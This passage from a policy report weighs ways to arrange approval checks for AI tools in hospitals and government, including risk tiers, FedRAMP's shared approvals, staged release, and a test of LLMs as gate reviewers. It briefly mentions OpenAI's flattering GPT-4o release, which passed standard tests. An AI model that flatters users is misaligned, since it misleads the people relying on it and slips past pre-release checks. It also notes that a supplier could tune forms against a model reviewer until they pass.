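The pilot gave the city evidence that the reviewers lacked, from applicants the developers had never seen and from a comparison with what caseworkers would have done without the model. Past investigations cover only people someone had already chosen to investigate, so a correction that makes the model fair on those files may not make it fair to all applicants. Another reviewer reading the same test results would probably have approved the model too, because all the reviewers depended on the same files. Some of the reversal may be chance, since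 only a fraction of 1,600 applications can have been wrongly flagged, but the city did not need to settle that to drop a model that was no better than its staff.

With a veto, the Participation Council would have stopped Smart Check earlier and saved the city money. But its members objected to scoring applicants at all, so they would probably have refused a fair and accurate model too.

Amsterdam's experience supports OMB's decision to make pilots easier to start, as long as an agency measures errors for different groups and is willing to stop the pilot. It does not support moving a tool back to the pilot stage after months in operation, as ICE did with its licence plate reader.

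### One veto and no published gates

The US government used a very different kind of veto on the most advanced commercial models in 2026. A June executive order asked developers to give the government early access to their top models, up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice. A hospital supplier can read the form it has to complete, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release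 information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic's models were delayed by 19 days, but not whether withdrawing them prevented any harm.

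## Other ways to arrange the same checks

An organisation can ask the same specialists the same questions without giving each of them a veto in turn. It can change when the teams start, how much they ask, how many bodies rely on one answer, and who makes the final decision.

### Side by side, or in one room

If five teams each need six weeks to review a tool, reviewing in sequence takes thirty weeks and reviewing in parallel takes six. The time saved matters most where staff are likely to turn to unapproved tools while they wait. But in a parallel review, some teams will spend weeks on a tool that another team is about to refuse.

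Suppose, with invented figures, that the cyber security team refuses 60% of proposals and the other four teams refuse 10% each. Every arrangement in the table approves the same 26 out of every 100 proposals.

| Arrangement | Weeks to approval | Reviews per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| All five teams in parallel | 6 | 500 |
| In sequence, security first | 30 | 238 |
| In sequence, security last | 30 | 410 |
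| Security first, then the other four in parallel | 12 | 260 |

A sequence saves more than half the work if the team most likely to refuse goes first. If each of the five teams refuses 10% of systems, it saves only 18%, which is not much for 24 extra weeks. The last arrangement keeps most of both benefits, but a hospital can use it only if it has records of which team refuses most often.

Parallel review doesn't reduce gap risks and may make them worse, because no team can read what an earlier one found. A joint meeting lets the teams compare conditions, so the clinical safety officer might learn about the privacy team's one-day deletion rule. In one NHS trust, approval came sooner after the clinical safety officer joined a longer project meeting, though that is a single case with no comparison. The FDA's integrated review does something similar in writing.

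Meetings have their own drawbacks. A committee that meets every two months can delay a finished file, a confident first speaker can sway the others, and reviewers may check less carefully if they expect colleagues to speak up. One simple precaution is for each team to write down its findings before the meeting, as the NHS panels that chose chest imaging tools did with their scores.

### Fewer checks for smaller risks

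A hospital can also save time by asking fewer questions about tools that can do little harm. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sorts AI uses into four tiers and sets checks and minimum standards for each.

| Tier | Example | Main checks | Most unsupported claims allowed | Largest accuracy gap between groups |
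|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Searching documents without personal data | Basic testing, light privacy and security checks | 10% | 15 points |
| Medium | Drafting assistants for staff | Wider testing, a bias check, some simulated attacks | 5% | 10 points |
| High | Deciding which benefit claims come first | Formal validation, expert panels, thorough simulated attacks | 2% | 5 points |
| Critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences | Independent assurance, external audit, recertification every quarter | 1% | 3 points |

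This answers the complaint that chains delay harmless tools and overburden small suppliers. The principle has support from drug approval, where the best standard of proof for a pancreatic cancer drug is much less strict than for a prostate cancer drug. The reference model dates only from May 2026 and is a design with no results so far.

People will argue over the tier because so much depends on it. The letter-drafting tool could be medium-tier because it is a drafting assistant, or high-tier because a wrong letter can affect a patient's treatment. In a clinic that sends 200 letters a week, the medium standard would allow about ten with an unsupported claim, and the high standard about four. If the supplier changed the underlying model, a medium-tier service would repeat some tests, while a high-tier one would stop until staff had revalidated it. Under the reference model, the service's owner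 is accountable for choosing the tier after consulting lawyers and the data protection officer. US agencies had a similar choice and decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. It would be safer if someone with no stake in the launch confirmed the tier.

Tiers can also become stricter over time, because departments may tighten CDDO's numerical standards without permission but need approval from a governance board to relax them. One part of the reference model requires a privacy impact assessment for every service, while another requires only a legal screen for low-risk ones. Pahlka's account of American security controls suggests that most officials will choose the stricter reading.

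### One approval for many organisations

Hundreds of hospitals review the same few products, so another way to save work is to review each product once. The largest example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which US agencies share security reviews of cloud services. Before it began in the early 2010s, each agency reviewed a service separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. Now one full review goes into a shared file. Each agency that wants the service reads the file and decides whether to issue its own authority to operate, so it can still refuse the service without repeating the review.

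The shared approval step developed a backlog. FedRAMP (2025) describes the programme as in crisis in late 2024, when final approval took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. About 90 services were waiting, and the programme had planned to finish 50 that year. A new supplier also needed an agency to sponsor it. Because agencies could reuse each other's work, each had a reason to let another sponsor a service first. An industry group complained that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other agencies' work.

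FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff to the backlog. In the year to September 2025 it approved 131 services, agencies issued 350 new approvals that reused existing files, and the time for final review fell to under 30 days. That August, the agency that houses the programme had put it at about five weeks (GSA, 2025). Part of the gain came because reviewers focused on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk and no longer tried to eliminate all risk. The figures are good evidence about delay, but they do not show whether the faster approvals were as sound as the earlier ones.

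The programme has also redesigned the review itself. The new route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on evidence that software can check automatically and less on written descriptions. The first pilot drew 26 complete applications, and staff managed to review 13, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A second pilot received 14 qualifying applications and produced its first approvals in March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). The programme opened the route to other suppliers in August, about five months behind schedule, and will stop taking new applications on the old route on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). In November it announced the first full 20x certification in Class C (the main classes run from A to D), according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). The log also shows that the programme stopped publishing its figures on reuse in July, which makes it harder for outsiders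 to measure the programme's main benefit.

Reusing an approval can also spread a mistake. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the service in early 2020, and FedRAMP started its own review that April. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. They still did not have the diagrams after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. By then agencies could already use the service, and some outside the Justice Department had adopted it because the department's approval suggested that it met federal standards.

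A new team tried again in 2024, but it reviewed only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High that December, with conditions, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies that already relied on it. Each agency that reused the first approval had made refusal more disruptive. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that its products meet the requirements. ProPublica does not link the approval to a breach, so the case is evidence only that the veto was weakened.

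An invented example shows how sharing a review affects risk. Suppose 20 hospitals consider the same faulty tool, and each review has an 80% chance of catching the fault.

- If each hospital does its own review, an average of four adopt the tool. At least one hospital will almost certainly find the fault and could warn the others.
- If all 20 rely on one review, the average is still four, but either every hospital adopts the tool or none does.
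- If the hospitals spend some of the work they have saved on a second independent review, and either reviewer can refuse, the average falls to 0.8.

Sharing is therefore safer only if the organisations put some of the saving into a better review.

The NHS plans something similar. In July 2025 the government announced "innovator passports" in *'Innovator passports' set to accelerate cutting-edge NHS care*. Once one NHS organisation has robustly assessed a product, others will not be able to insist on repeating the assessment. The government promised the passports within two years, and the trade body ABHI said at the time that the programme was at an early stage. Suppliers would no longer have to rewrite the same answers for every trust, which should help newcomers most, if they can find a first hospital willing to assess their product.

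The announcement's examples are wound dressings, coverings for cardiac devices and rapid flu tests, which work much the same way in any hospital. AI tools depend more on the computer systems around them. The fault that sent more than 100 copies of one scan to a fracture tool appeared only when one hospital connected the tool to its own imaging system. A passport could sensibly cover the supplier's encryption and the model's accuracy on standard recordings, and each hospital could still test its own connection. The announcement does not explain how passports would fit with DCB0160, the standard under which each hospital analyses the hazards in its own clinics.

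Health research already divides the work this way. In England, and later in Wales, a single approval replaced the separate permissions researchers needed from each NHS hospital. It covers the legal and governance checks and includes an ethics committee's opinion. Each hospital then confirms only that it has the staff and facilities to take part. AI products bought for ordinary care do not qualify, which is one reason hospitals and suppliers argue about whether a project counts as research.

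### One person who argues for the whole tool

A shared approval cannot show how a tool's parts will work together in a particular hospital, and a joint meeting may end with nobody responsible for the result. A hospital could instead make one person responsible for the whole tool. That person would write a single safety case for the tool as the hospital will use it, and the specialist teams would supply evidence and look for flaws in its argument.

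If the safety case for the letter-drafting tool relied on staff checking doubtful letters against the recording, the owner would have to reconcile that with the deletion rule. In a chain of separate sign-offs, nobody has to cover both in the same document. Having an owner therefore addresses gap risks more directly than the other arrangements do. It also gives investigators someone to question if a patient is harmed.

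CDDO requires every AI service to have a single senior owner, and a named person who can pause the AI or switch it off. But the reference model is unclear about who makes the final decision. In one place a departmental assurance board approves the launch, which would give the board a veto. In another the owner is accountable for the launch and only consults the board, so the owner could launch against its advice.

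Owners usually want their projects to succeed, so an owner who answers to nobody is dangerous, as Canada's Phoenix pay system showed. A safety case can also become a formality. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe.

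The owner therefore needs a critic who can inspect the running tool and refuse it. A good critic would start by trying to show that the tool is unsafe, against the owner's case that it is safe. The critic holds one veto over the whole tool, in place of five or six vetoes over parts of it, and can weigh a small privacy risk against a large clinical benefit. But this also leaves only one person to pressure or mislead.

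HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) argues that the safety of AI in health care is not any single organisation's responsibility. A hospital's owner cannot see inside the supplier's model or make the supplier report a fault found at another hospital. One owner can close gaps between the hospital's own teams, but gaps between the hospital, the supplier and the regulator need contracts and national rules.

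### Release in stages

A safety case written before launch depends on predictions about how people will use the tool. Staged release tests those predictions on a small scale. CDDO divides a project into a pilot, a trial with a limited number of users under controlled conditions, a wider trial, and full use, and the team must produce new evidence at each stage. When the team updates its own model in a high-risk service, the new version handles 5% of the work, then 25%, then all of it, and staff can switch it off at any point.

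British regulators are moving the same way for medical devices. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, recommended an approval that works like a learner driver's L-plates, according to the announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Hospitals would use a new tool under close supervision before it received fuller approval. The health technology news site HTN reports that the first users would be health care providers that can show they are ready for AI, and that their evidence would support the full approval. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations and promised to monitor AI devices throughout their use, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

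Patients would get useful tools sooner, and hospitals could find faults that no form would reveal. Amsterdam's three-month pilot found such faults in a fraud model that had passed its earlier tests. But the first patients bear more risk, and results from well-prepared hospitals may not hold in a hospital with older computers and nobody free to check the output.

A small pilot can also miss rare errors. Suppose the letter-drafting tool makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 letters. One consultant who writes 60 letters a week would produce about 1,020 in four months, the longest pilot NHS England allows. The chance that at least one contains a dangerous error is about 64%. With three consultants it rises to about 95%. A pilot of 300 letters would contain no dangerous error about three times in four. Even when an error occurs, the pilot reveals it only if the consultant notices it, which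 becomes less likely once reading the drafts feels like a formality.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on what it finds. The FDA's safety office could see the danger of Vioxx but had no power over the drug. FedRAMP, by contrast, recently backed a small rule with a real penalty. In 2025 its emergency messages failed to reach suppliers that did not look after their inboxes, so it now requires suppliers to answer such messages promptly to keep their certification (FedRAMP, 2026). Withdrawing a widely used product is much harder, as it proved with GCC High. A hospital should therefore decide before launch which error rate would make it stop, and keep the old way of writing letters working until the trial ends.

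Updates raise the same problem, since a hospital cannot repeat its whole approval every time a supplier changes the model. American law has offered a partial solution since December 2022. When a company applies to the FDA to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and why the device will remain safe and effective. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

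A hospital could write a similar plan into its contract. The supplier could update the letter-drafting tool if the hospital's test on 1,000 recorded consultations showed that the new version made no more dangerous errors than the old one. This would shorten the wait for improvements, but the hospital would accept versions no reviewer had seen, and the test would catch only the errors it measured. OpenAI's standard tests looked good before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Members of the UK commission agreed that such plans need to be combined with monitoring after release, according to its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026).

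### Software as a reviewer

All this monitoring and retesting needs staff, which many hospitals lack. AI models might do some of the work. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, tested three of them on 300 projects that a program had invented, along with their files. Each project went through five or six gates, such as security, legal and architecture reviews. At each gate the model had to decide whether the project could go ahead, list the faults and the actions needed, and quote its evidence. It passed the gate only if every part of its answer was right. For comparison, a plain program applied the written rules to the same structured facts.

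| Reviewer | Correct decisions | Gates passed in full | Projects with every gate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% | 83% | 42% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95% | 74% | 25% |
| Rule program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Small failure rates compound along a chain. If a reviewer passes 95% of gates and its failures are independent, it passes all five gates of a shorter route about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and all six gates of a longer one about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Canale warns against multiplying this way because the failures may not be independent. If they were, GPT-5.6 Luna would have completed about 36% of the projects and DeepSeek about 19%, but both did better. A model that failed at one gate was more likely to fail at another in the same project.

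All of Gemini's decisions were right, even on the 23% of projects scored as failures. All 85 of its failures were in quoting evidence. In one case, it copied two correct values in the wrong order. If the scoring ignores such harmless differences, Gemini passes 99% of gates and 95% of projects. The other two models made a few worse mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna approved one project at legal review although it had no data-processing agreement, and DeepSeek entered a placeholder approval for a project it should have refused. The models were also inconsistent. When Canale ran 15 of the projects three more times, Gemini passed every gate on all three attempts for only nine.

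The rule program's perfect score suggests that a hospital should use ordinary software for any rule it can state exactly, such as "refuse if there is no data-processing agreement". A language model might be more useful for finding the relevant facts in a supplier's documents, but the test did not measure that separately, because the models could read the facts in a prepared table.

Automated review would mainly address the complaint about delay, though it may save less work than the pass rates suggest. Canale describes an organisation that leaves the hardest 20% of cases to people. If those cases take twice as long as the average one, they account for 40% of the original work. If staff also need 50% more time for each case because they must reconstruct what the software did, they do 60% of the original work. Automation also carries a risk that Canale did not test. If a hospital used the same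 model at every gate, each review could miss the same problems, and a supplier with access to that model could rewrite its forms until they passed.

The test also shows little about gap risks. One set of rules determined the invented projects, the policies the models applied and the correct answers, so a model would lose no marks for missing a danger that no rule mentioned. To test for gap risks, a researcher would have to plant faults that arise from a combination of parts and see whether any reviewer noticed them without a rule to prompt it.

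A better reviewer also cannot make up for missing information. Canale constructed two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. They differed only in a separate data file, which recorded the supplier's background checks. The right decision was to approve one version and send the other back, but no reviewer, whether a person or a program, could tell them apart from the Word documents alone.
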